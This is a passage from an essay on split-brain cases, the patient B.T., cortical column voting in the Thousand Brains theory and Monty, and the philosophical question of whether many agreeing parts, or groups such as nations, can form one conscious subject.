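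The two sides also disagree about what the 2017 data show. Pinto and colleagues report that patients could identify a stimulus with every kind of response. Volz and colleagues say that when the response came from the "wrong" hemisphere, patients could report where a stimulus was but not what it was.

Volz and colleagues favour two streams of consciousness, partly because the hemispheres can work in parallel. In a 1994 study, split-brain patients found a visual target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, while healthy participants were no faster. But unconscious processes run in parallel in everyone, so this result is better evidence that the hemispheres search separately than that each has its own conscious experience.

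Shared responses are just as ambiguous. De Haan and colleagues observe that two agents could have learned to coordinate their behaviour, or one agent could be receiving information that does not fit together, like a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

### A centimetre of fibres

If columns need only a few voting connections, a partial cut should do little damage. A patient known as B.T. provides a test. His surgeon intended to cut the whole callosum but stopped when an artery became congested and it was too dangerous to continue. According to UC Santa Barbara, about a centimetre of fibres remained in the splenium, at the back of the callosum.

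In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared B.T. with three patients who had undergone complete callosotomies. The splenium is usually associated with vision, so they expected B.T. to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed them all.

| Task | B.T. | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
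| Feel a touch on one hand, indicate the same place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand, blindfolded | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The touch task gives the clearest contrast. T.J. located all 26 touches correctly when she responded with the same hand, so the problem was not a loss of feeling. The naming task is less convincing because B.T. and N.R. differed by only one correct answer. Bekir and colleagues treat N.R.'s score as chance because they assume a one-in-five probability of guessing each object. If N.R. did not know which five objects to expect, guessing would be much harder, and three correct answers would suggest some transfer.

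In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found the same contrast in brain scans. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely correlated in patients with some surviving fibres, but complete cuts severely disrupted these correlations. However, *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* found activity on both sides in the primary visual and auditory networks of all its callosotomy patients. Correlated activity doesn't necessarily mean that the hemispheres are communicating, because both may be responding to a common source.

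At first sight, B.T. fits Hawkins's claim that voting works well when each column connects to a small, random subset of the others. The reasoning, given in a reply in markNZed's forum thread, is that if 1% of neurons are active at a time, a cell needs only 20 to 30 synapses to recognise a pattern, however many neurons there are. The arithmetic supports this. If a cell has 20 such synapses and responds when at least ten are active, unrelated activity has about a two-in-a-quadrillion chance of triggering it.

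But B.T.'s surviving fibres are concentrated in one place rather than spread at random, so touch information may have to take a detour through regions that the splenium connects. Votes in the 2017 model could not take this detour while he was blindfolded, because his visual columns had no input of their own. Bekir and colleagues mention recent evidence that splenial fibres also reach the temporal lobes. If these fibres carry abstract information about objects instead of raw sensation, as the paper suggests they may, the process would look more like a broadcast than a vote.

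B.T. may also have had time to recover. The researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, while some earlier patients with only the splenium left had shown selective problems within six months. Because columns learn how to vote, the theory allows for such recovery if the remaining fibres can form new associations. But nobody tested B.T. soon after surgery, so he may never have had the problems. Either way, his case is evidence against the view that subcortical pathways are enough for full integration, because all four patients had them and only B.T. performed normally.

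### How many streams of consciousness?

Researchers have proposed at least four interpretations of a complete split.

The **two-stream** view holds that each hemisphere has its own experience, which explains why the speaking hemisphere denies seeing what the left hand can identify. It less easily explains the patients' unified behaviour outside the laboratory, although shared surroundings, a shared body and cross-cueing could account for much of it.

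*The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (Pinto, de Haan and Lamme, 2017) defends the **one-stream** view, in which one perceiver has both sets of visual experiences but cannot compare them. This view separates phenomenal unity from access unity, because a patient could experience a square on the left together with a circle on the right and still be unable to say whether they match. It is hard to explain what joins the experiences when so little information passes between the hemispheres.

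In 2008, the philosopher Tim Bayne proposed a **switching** view, in which there is only one stream of consciousness at any moment, but it moves between the hemispheres as attention shifts. Experiments with composite faces fit this idea. When patients saw half of one face on the left and half of another on the right, they mostly relied on the right half to name the face and on the left half to find a matching picture. The task may have determined which hemisphere was conscious. It is harder for this view to explain how both hemispheres can perform tasks at the same time, unless one can do a demanding visual task unconsciously while the other is conscious.

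On the **partial-unity** view, the hemispheres share some experiences but not others. For example, a patient might experience a flash's location through both hemispheres, its shape through the right only, and a spoken word through the left only. The location would be unified with both the shape and the word, but the shape and the word would not be unified with each other. This view fits the pattern of surviving abilities better than a clean division does. But it requires a kind of experience that Bayne and Chalmers suspected was impossible, and fitting the abilities cannot show that such experience is possible.

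Column voting does not show which of these views is correct. It allows for two groups of columns that each reach their own agreement, but it does not determine how many subjects those groups belong to. The switching view would also need a process that makes only one group's result conscious at a time, which voting does not provide.

### Removing the connections one by one

According to de Haan and colleagues, global workspace theory and integrated information theory both seem to predict two conscious agents after a complete cut. Global workspace theory does so because each hemisphere has its own prefrontal regions to broadcast from, and integrated information theory because the connections within each hemisphere are far stronger than those between them. But neither prediction is certain while subcortical connections remain. The theories differ more clearly about partial cuts.

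In workspace theories, unity depends on whether a signal from one hemisphere can still ignite activity in the other. Suppose the signal's strength on arrival is proportional to the fraction of fibres that survive, and ignition has a steep threshold at 0.5. A stimulus of strength 1 would then almost always cross if 60% of the fibres survived, and almost never if 40% did. A stimulus of strength 0.8 would usually fail even with 60% of the fibres, because it would arrive at 0.48. A patient near the threshold could therefore have one workspace for vivid stimuli and two for faint ones, and attention could determine whether a particular stimulus crosses.

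In integrated information theory, the two hemispheres form a single complex, or conscious system, only if their φₛ together is higher than that of either hemisphere alone. Suppose they have a φₛ of 30 together when all the fibres between them are intact, and 10 each alone. If the joint value falls in proportion to the number of surviving fibres, the single complex splits into two once fewer than a third remain. Real values would not fall so neatly, but losing a single fibre could still turn one conscious system into two with almost no change in behaviour.

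B.T. performed normally after losing most of his callosum, which suggests a threshold for function, roughly as a workspace theorist would expect. This result is also compatible with integrated information theory, because normal performance does not show whether he has one complex or two.

Several measurements could help to separate the possibilities:

- **Competition between the sides.** The P300, an electrical response about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, may reflect conscious processing. In a 1990 study of split-brain patients, it was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once. This suggests that the hemispheres still shared some limited resource. If the workspace splits as connections disappear, the reduction should disappear too.
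- **Independent choices.** De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to choose one of four options by imagining a particular activity, then decoding the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree on about 25% of trials. Shared habits or subcortical signals could raise the figure, however, and a hemisphere might choose unconsciously.
- **Idle connections.** Researchers could briefly silence surviving fibres while they carried no signals. A workspace theorist would expect no change in what was conscious. Integrated information theory allows for a change, because φₛ depends on what connections could do as well as on what they are doing.

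The last comparison distinguishes the theories most directly but is the hardest to check. If silencing an idle fibre changes no signals, the patient cannot report any difference. Researchers could stimulate one hemisphere with a magnetic pulse and measure how far the response spread. This would reveal the fibres' causal influence, but not whether that influence affected experience.

Recurrent processing theory, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, separates consciousness from attention and report. According to de Haan and colleagues, it implies that a mind could stay unified without integrating its information. They cite evidence that healthy people track moving objects on the left and right independently, with each hemisphere tracking one side, yet seem to experience all the objects together. If consciousness stayed unified however many fibres researchers removed, that would support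 Lamme's theory and challenge the other two.

Researchers might be able to do part of this test in a single patient who has the operation in stages. Skinner, Volz and colleagues have begun to compare electrical activity before surgery with activity after partial or complete cuts. Opportunities for such comparisons are scarce because complete operations are now rare. *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (University of Amsterdam, 2017) also notes that the number of patients is falling quickly.

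### The same cut in Monty

In a thousand-brains system, researchers could remove exactly the connections they wanted. For example, they could take eight learning modules that all vote with one another and divide them into two groups of four. There would then be 24 one-way links within the groups and 32 between them. The researchers could delete those 32 links one at a time while one group sensed a mug's handle and the other sensed its plain wall.

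Monty's voting rule suggests what would happen. Suppose the modules at the wall cannot choose between a mug and a soup can, so they give both a vote of 1. The modules at the handle give the mug 1 and the can −1. If all the locations match, every vote has equal weight and modules send votes for all their hypotheses, a module at the wall receives these average scores in the first round:

| Links from the other group | Average for mug | Average for can | Mug's lead |
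|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.14 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single link provides almost half the benefit of four. Even if only one module at the wall had such a link, the link would change that module's scores and therefore its next votes to the rest of its group. The two groups should therefore keep reaching the same answer, though more slowly, until very few links remained. Researchers could also compare random deletions with a cut that spared only the links of one pair of modules, as B.T.'s operation spared fibres in one place.

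The experiment would need to control for Monty's version of cross-cueing. The groups share a motor system, so if one group moved the sensors to the handle, the other could identify the mug without receiving a vote. Moving the sensors along a fixed path would prevent this. If each group sensed a different object, cutting the links might even improve performance, because neither group would receive votes about the other's object.

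These results would show how many connections the modules need in order to agree, and whether it matters where those connections are. They would not show whether the cut had divided an experience, because Monty's scores would be the same whether it had one experience, two or none. Under integrated information theory, deleting a vote in software would also be the wrong kind of cut, because the computer's physical wiring would stay the same.

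## Could many agreeing models amount to one subject?

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. No matter how close together the men stand or how hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence.

James thought the same was true of feelings inside one head. A hundred feelings packed together would still be a hundred feelings, and none would include any awareness of the others. If the group had a feeling of its own, it would be a 101st feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the other hundred. He compared the error of treating separate feelings as one combined feeling to treating a² + b² as (a + b)². If a is 3 and b is 4, the first is 25 and the second is 49.

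Unlike the twelve men, each cortical column has a model of the whole object, so the columns are more like twelve people who all know the same few sentences. Each person hears one word, and they confer until they agree which sentence the words came from. All twelve then think the whole sentence, but these are still twelve thoughts. In *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of two people at a concert who drink the same beer and hear the same music. One person's taste of the beer is not joined to the other's hearing of the music.

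When columns differ in content, they are like William James's twelve men, who each think of one word of a sentence while none is conscious of the whole sentence. Even after a vote, one column may represent the cup as white and another may represent it as warm, but no column represents it as both.

### What James's argument rules out

According to James, things combine only by acting on something else. Muscle fibres produce a joint pull because they all pull on the same tendon. Fibres cut from the tendon could contract just as hard but would produce no joint pull. Voting seems to meet this requirement, because each column's activity reflects the combined effect of votes from many others. But this happens separately in every column, so there are as many combined results as columns.

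James objected to building an experience out of smaller experiences, but he accepted that one experience could accompany one large brain process whose parts felt nothing. In the same way, a pound weight can tip a balance that an ounce would not move. He also pointed out that cutting the paths between parts of the brain breaks up consciousness. If small feelings merged in a purely mental realm, cutting nerves should make no difference.

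His argument is therefore a serious problem only for someone who thinks that each column has its own experience. If no column does, there are no separate experiences to merge, and the question is whether the columns' joint activity is the kind of process that has an experience.

### The case for one subject

Many materialists think a brain is conscious because of how its parts work together. On this view, columns that jointly produce one being's memory, speech and behaviour could make up one subject, even without a centre. Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014) supports this with two imaginary species.

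Schwitzgebel imagines "supersquids" that are as intelligent as people but have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. A supersquid can detach its tentacles and send them across the sea while they continue to think together. It reports a single stream of experience throughout. Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist has no good reason to doubt this report just because water separates the parts.

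The "antheads" look like woolly mammoths and talk like people. Each has ten million insects in place of neurons, and the insects respond to one another's signals. The anthead enjoys Shakespeare's plays, although none of its insects knows anything about Shakespeare. This thought experiment is closer to the Thousand Brains theory, since each insect has its own senses and nervous system.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing able to feel pain has parts that can feel pain separately. Ned Block replied with another thought experiment, in which tiny conscious creatures enter someone's brain and take over the work of its neurons so well that the person's behaviour never changes. Putnam's rule implies that the person would stop being conscious, although nobody, including the person, would report a difference.

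These examples make it plausible that one subject can have scattered parts, and perhaps parts with minds, but they give little support to the idea that voting alone can produce a subject. Supersquids and antheads remember, plan and describe their experiences as single agents, which requires their parts to share far more than votes for the same object. The argument works for a brain in which columns vote and other connections make the columns' contents available together.

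### The case for many

The neurobiologist Semir Zeki argued in 2003 that visual consciousness consists of many "micro-consciousnesses". His evidence was that the brain processes colour, motion and other attributes in separate systems, which finish at different times. He proposed that activity at each site can be conscious without further processing elsewhere, and that binding then combines experiences that already exist.

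*The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* describes Zeki's three levels of consciousness, from micro-consciousnesses to a unified consciousness. Higher levels arise later, so different "observers" in the same brain may experience one event at slightly different times. The unified experience lasts longest.

If columns worked in this way, there might be thousands of small experiences of the same cup, and voting might be what united them. Hawkins and colleagues do not propose this. This idea also faces James's objection, because a vote changes how strongly a column supports a hypothesis, and it is hard to see how that could turn two experiences into one.

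Another objection is that a micro-consciousness could not contain form alone. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that nobody can be conscious of a form without some surface property, such as colour. Even in an illusory conjunction, the shape appears with a colour, though the wrong one. People can, however, see a diffuse colour without any form. The objection is less of a problem for column models, because a column in the 2017 network already represents features at locations on an object.

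Victor Lamme's theory allows for many experiences in another way. Lamme holds that recurrent processing, in which cells send signals back and forth, can make activity in the visual areas conscious without involving the prefrontal cortex. *Integration*, part of an essay by Lamme, gives an example from V1, where cells respond identically to two displays for about 100 milliseconds, then differently according to the wider context. Signals from neighbouring cells and higher areas could both contribute to the change.

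Votes between columns are also recurrent. If local recurrence is enough for experience, a group of columns sensing a cup could have one experience while a group sensing the table had another. This inference goes further than Lamme, who describes conscious vision as a single percept that combines all the information. In *The function of conscious vision*, he says that a magnetic pulse or a second image can interrupt this integration, and that there is then seemingly no conscious sensation, although the brain has detected many features. On this version of the theory, separate groups of columns that had not yet combined their results might have no experience.

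Researchers still disagree about whether local activity is enough for conscious perception. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) write in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that the field is divided between sensory and cognitive theories, both of which have experimental support.

Many experiences do not necessarily mean many subjects. O'Brien and Opie (1998), in *The disunity of consciousness*, argued that a person's experience at any moment is an aggregate of elements, each produced by a different mechanism in the brain. All those elements could still belong to one person. Inferring many subjects from many experiences requires a further premise, that a single subject cannot have experiences that lack phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that this premise is true but have not proved it.

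### Is there anything further to know?

In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992), the philosopher Dennett and the neuropsychologist Kinsbourne reject an idea that both sides of this dispute may take for granted, that there is a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. They call this imagined place the "Cartesian Theater." In the article that began the debate, they answered "Nowhere" to the question of where it all comes together.

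According to the "multiple drafts" model, the brain continuously revises many partial interpretations in different places. Each small judgment affects others, and those that don't fit tend to drop out, so the drafts become fairly coherent without a "Master Judge". Column voting could be one way this happens.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's main argument concerns timing. If a spot of one colour flashes and a spot of another colour follows it a short distance away, people often see a single spot move and change colour halfway. The brain can't have registered the second colour before the second flash, so it might have delayed the experience until it had filled in the movement, or revised the memory of an earlier experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that at this timescale there is no fact about which happened, because there is no exact moment when information enters consciousness.

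The same reasoning applies to the three modules that needed two rounds of voting to agree on an upright bowl. If the modules were part of a conscious brain, a supporter of multiple drafts would see no need to ask in which round the brain became conscious of the bowl. On this view, once we know what each module represented and how it affected memory, speech and action, there is nothing further to discover.

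Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument is about when an experience occurs, but one could extend it to the number of subjects. Once we had a full account of what the columns influence, there would then be no further fact about whether their experiences were "really" joined. However, a theorist could accept the argument about timing and still insist that there is a definite number of experiencers. Dennett and Kinsbourne also deny that their model simply replaces one theatre with thousands of small ones, so it does not support the idea that each column is a subject.

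The model explains coherence better than it explains phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers would point out that experiences can be joined without fitting together. For example, the parts of an impossible staircase in a drawing cannot all belong to one real object, but the viewer still sees them together. Someone who thinks this joint experience is a further fact will say that the multiple drafts model leaves it out, while Dennett and Kinsbourne would ask what difference the further fact makes.

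### Could there be no definite number?

In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that split-brain patients might not have any whole number of minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Unity of Consciousness* lists his article among the works that revived interest in the topic.

Schwitzgebel's imaginary animals provide an argument for this view. He describes a less intelligent relative of the supersquid whose limbs gradually evolve to live more independently. Eventually the central body does little except reproduce, and the limbs move together inside a hive that looks like a mammoth. The early members of the species are single animals with detachable limbs and their distant descendants are something like colonies, but no generation marks the change from one to many.

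Voting links could produce a similar series. Suppose engineers gradually join two separate networks of columns into one by adding one link at a time. If being a single subject depends on how well the parts work together, there may be a stage at which "one" and "two" are equally good answers to how many subjects there are, just as a stretch of rough country may have no definite number of hills.

James would object that a feeling differs from a hill because it exists only as someone feels it. A person who sees a white cup either feels its warmth in the same experience or does not, and it is hard to imagine an experience for which neither is true. Integrated information theory also implies that the number of subjects must be definite, since it allows only one of several overlapping systems to be conscious. Schwitzgebel finds it odd that, under this theory, one more postal ballot in a large enough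 election, organised in the right way, could make the nation conscious and every voter unconscious.

Both views about the number of subjects have strange consequences. If the number is always definite, adding or removing a single link can create or destroy a subject with almost no effect on behaviour. If it can be indefinite, it can be neither true nor false that some experiences belong together. *How to Live in the Moment* notes that researchers dispute whether split-brain cases show any division of phenomenal consciousness, so these cases do not settle the question.

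### Is a nation a subject?

Groups of people are a useful test because their members clearly communicate and reach agreement, yet few people think a company feels anything. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should be less confident that groups feel nothing. The United States takes in information, pursues goals, monitors itself and responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal. He says that if these abilities are enough for consciousness in rabbits and in antheads, his imagined aliens with insects in place of neurons, they should be enough for a country too. He is unsure whether this shows that the country is conscious or that materialists need a better theory.

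Several philosophers have proposed reasons the country might not be conscious. Fred Dretske suggested that its representations depend on the conscious states of its members. A treaty, for example, means something because people understand it. If this dependence matters, it counts against consciousness in nations but not in columns, whose signals don't depend on anyone's conscious intentions. Schwitzgebel replies to Dretske that citizens are parts of the nation, so the nation, unlike a thermometer, doesn't depend on outsiders for its meanings.

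François Kammerer proposed another principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel objected in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle might not exclude existing groups, that it made a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it seemed ad hoc.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) distinguishes awareness from experience. A company can be aware of a scandal in the sense that it holds, reports and acts on the information. Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agents with List, similarly treats an incorporated group as a new subject of beliefs and intentions. In *Consciousness Incorporated*, he asks separately whether such a group also brings a new kind of consciousness.

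List's answer depends on the theory of consciousness. He thinks that global workspace theory would permit a conscious group, provided the group had a suitable workspace, but doubts that such a workspace would explain experience. He prefers integrated information theory and gives three reasons to expect little integration in ordinary groups:

- Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units.
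- A governing board would still work reasonably well if random behaviour replaced some of its members.
- Most of the thinking happens inside individuals, and communication between them adds much less.

All three reasons apply well to columns. Hawkins describes each column as a complete learning system. In the 2017 network, random votes could not change the answer of a column whose own sensations fitted only one object. Monty identified almost all its objects at familiar angles without voting. A network held together only by votes is therefore more like one of List's organisations than like the densely integrated cortex he contrasts with them.

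But people do have experiences, so if the neocortex consists of such columns, either List's reasons are weaker than they look or the unity of experience depends on connections other than votes. The second seems more likely, because the brain has many such connections and the Thousand Brains theory includes some of them.

List's conclusion about groups is also disputable. He uses a simplified, early measure of integrated information and estimates it from general features of organisations. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues in reply that groups can in principle be conscious, and that there is some reason to think existing ones could achieve it.

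Schwitzgebel discusses a version of List's third reason that David Chalmers suggested without endorsing. On this version, a system is conscious only if its abilities come mainly from the relations between its parts rather than from what each part can do alone. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may come mostly from specialised visual systems that then pass on the result. This reply matters even more for the Thousand Brains theory, in which individual columns do much of the work of recognising objects.

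### How columns differ from a committee

Columns have to agree quickly. If the eyes move three times a second, the columns have about 300 milliseconds to reach an answer before new input arrives, whereas a committee may take hours. The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness may require brain areas to synchronise with millisecond precision, which no committee can do. But synchrony isn't sufficient, because people lose consciousness during generalised seizures, when brain activity is intense and synchronous. Schwitzgebel also doubts that it is necessary. If we met planet-sized aliens whose thoughts took hours to cross their brains, slowness alone would be a poor reason to deny that they had experiences.

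The amount of communication is harder to compare. Schwitzgebel estimates that the human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, from 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 each. The United States has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye. If only one in 300 of those cells' signals counts as communication from other people, the total is also about 10¹⁴. This count is generous, since it counts the same broadcast a million times if a million people watch it. Still, it suggests that the amount of communication alone doesn't distinguish brains from nations.

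Someone who has never seen a particular mug can learn from a friend that it is blue and has a chipped handle, but a column cannot learn this from a vote. In this respect, people communicate better than voting columns do. If rich communication were enough to create one subject, people in conversation would be a better candidate than voting columns.

Columns also share a body. They remain in it after reaching agreement, and one hand movement changes what many of them sense next. Sailors on a ship also travel together, and nobody concludes from this that the crew has one experience of the voyage. Shared action makes coordination useful and gives observers a reason to treat the parts as one agent, but it does not show that they have one point of view.

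Perhaps the most important difference between a committee and a brain is what we already know to be conscious. We know that each committee member is conscious and have to ask whether the group is too, whereas we know that a person is conscious but have no independent evidence that any of their cortical columns is. James's twelve men make a single group experience seem absurd partly because we begin with twelve known subjects, and we can't assume that about columns.

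### Does the vote have a result?

All these answers assume that there is a consensus for someone to experience. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, the contributor who argued that only an outside observer sees a result described voting as "our projection of an explanation onto the dynamics". Voters in an election all use the same ballot, but each column receives different signals and interprets them in its own way. James made a similar point about sums in general, using the example of a statue, which is a single thing to a spectator but may be just a collection of particles to an ant crawling over it.

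The objection is partly right. In the 2017 network, an experimenter needs a list of each column's codes to see that two different sets of cells both represent object B. Nothing in the network reads both sets and records that they match.

But the match also has effects that do not depend on an observer. The B cells in one column support the B cells in the other because the columns learned the object together. If an experimenter rewired the first column's B cells to support the second column's C cells instead, the second column could settle on C when its own sensory input fitted both B and C. The correspondence is therefore part of how the network works, even if "vote" is a loose name for it.

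A state can also be real without having a single location. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare consciousness to the British Empire, which existed even though it consisted only of its people and institutions. British officials signed a truce with the United States on 24 December 1814, but British forces fought at New Orleans the next month because the news had not reached them. Because officials learned of the truce at different times, there was no exact moment when the Empire as a whole learned of it.

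List gives a more general argument for treating groups as real agents. If economists have to attribute beliefs and goals to companies in their best theories of a market, we have reason to accept that companies have them. By the same standard, a consensus of columns is real if neuroscientists need it to explain why a person reaches for a cup. But meeting that standard would show only that the consensus helps explain behaviour. List accepts that companies have beliefs but doubts that they have experiences.

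A participant in markNZed's forum thread suggested that the percept might be in the active long-range connections between columns, with no single column containing it. That would give the consensus a physical basis spread across the cortex, and it would fit Hawkins's claim that people perceive only the voting. But it would also have the same problem as that claim, because a percept made only of votes could include the cup but not its whiteness.
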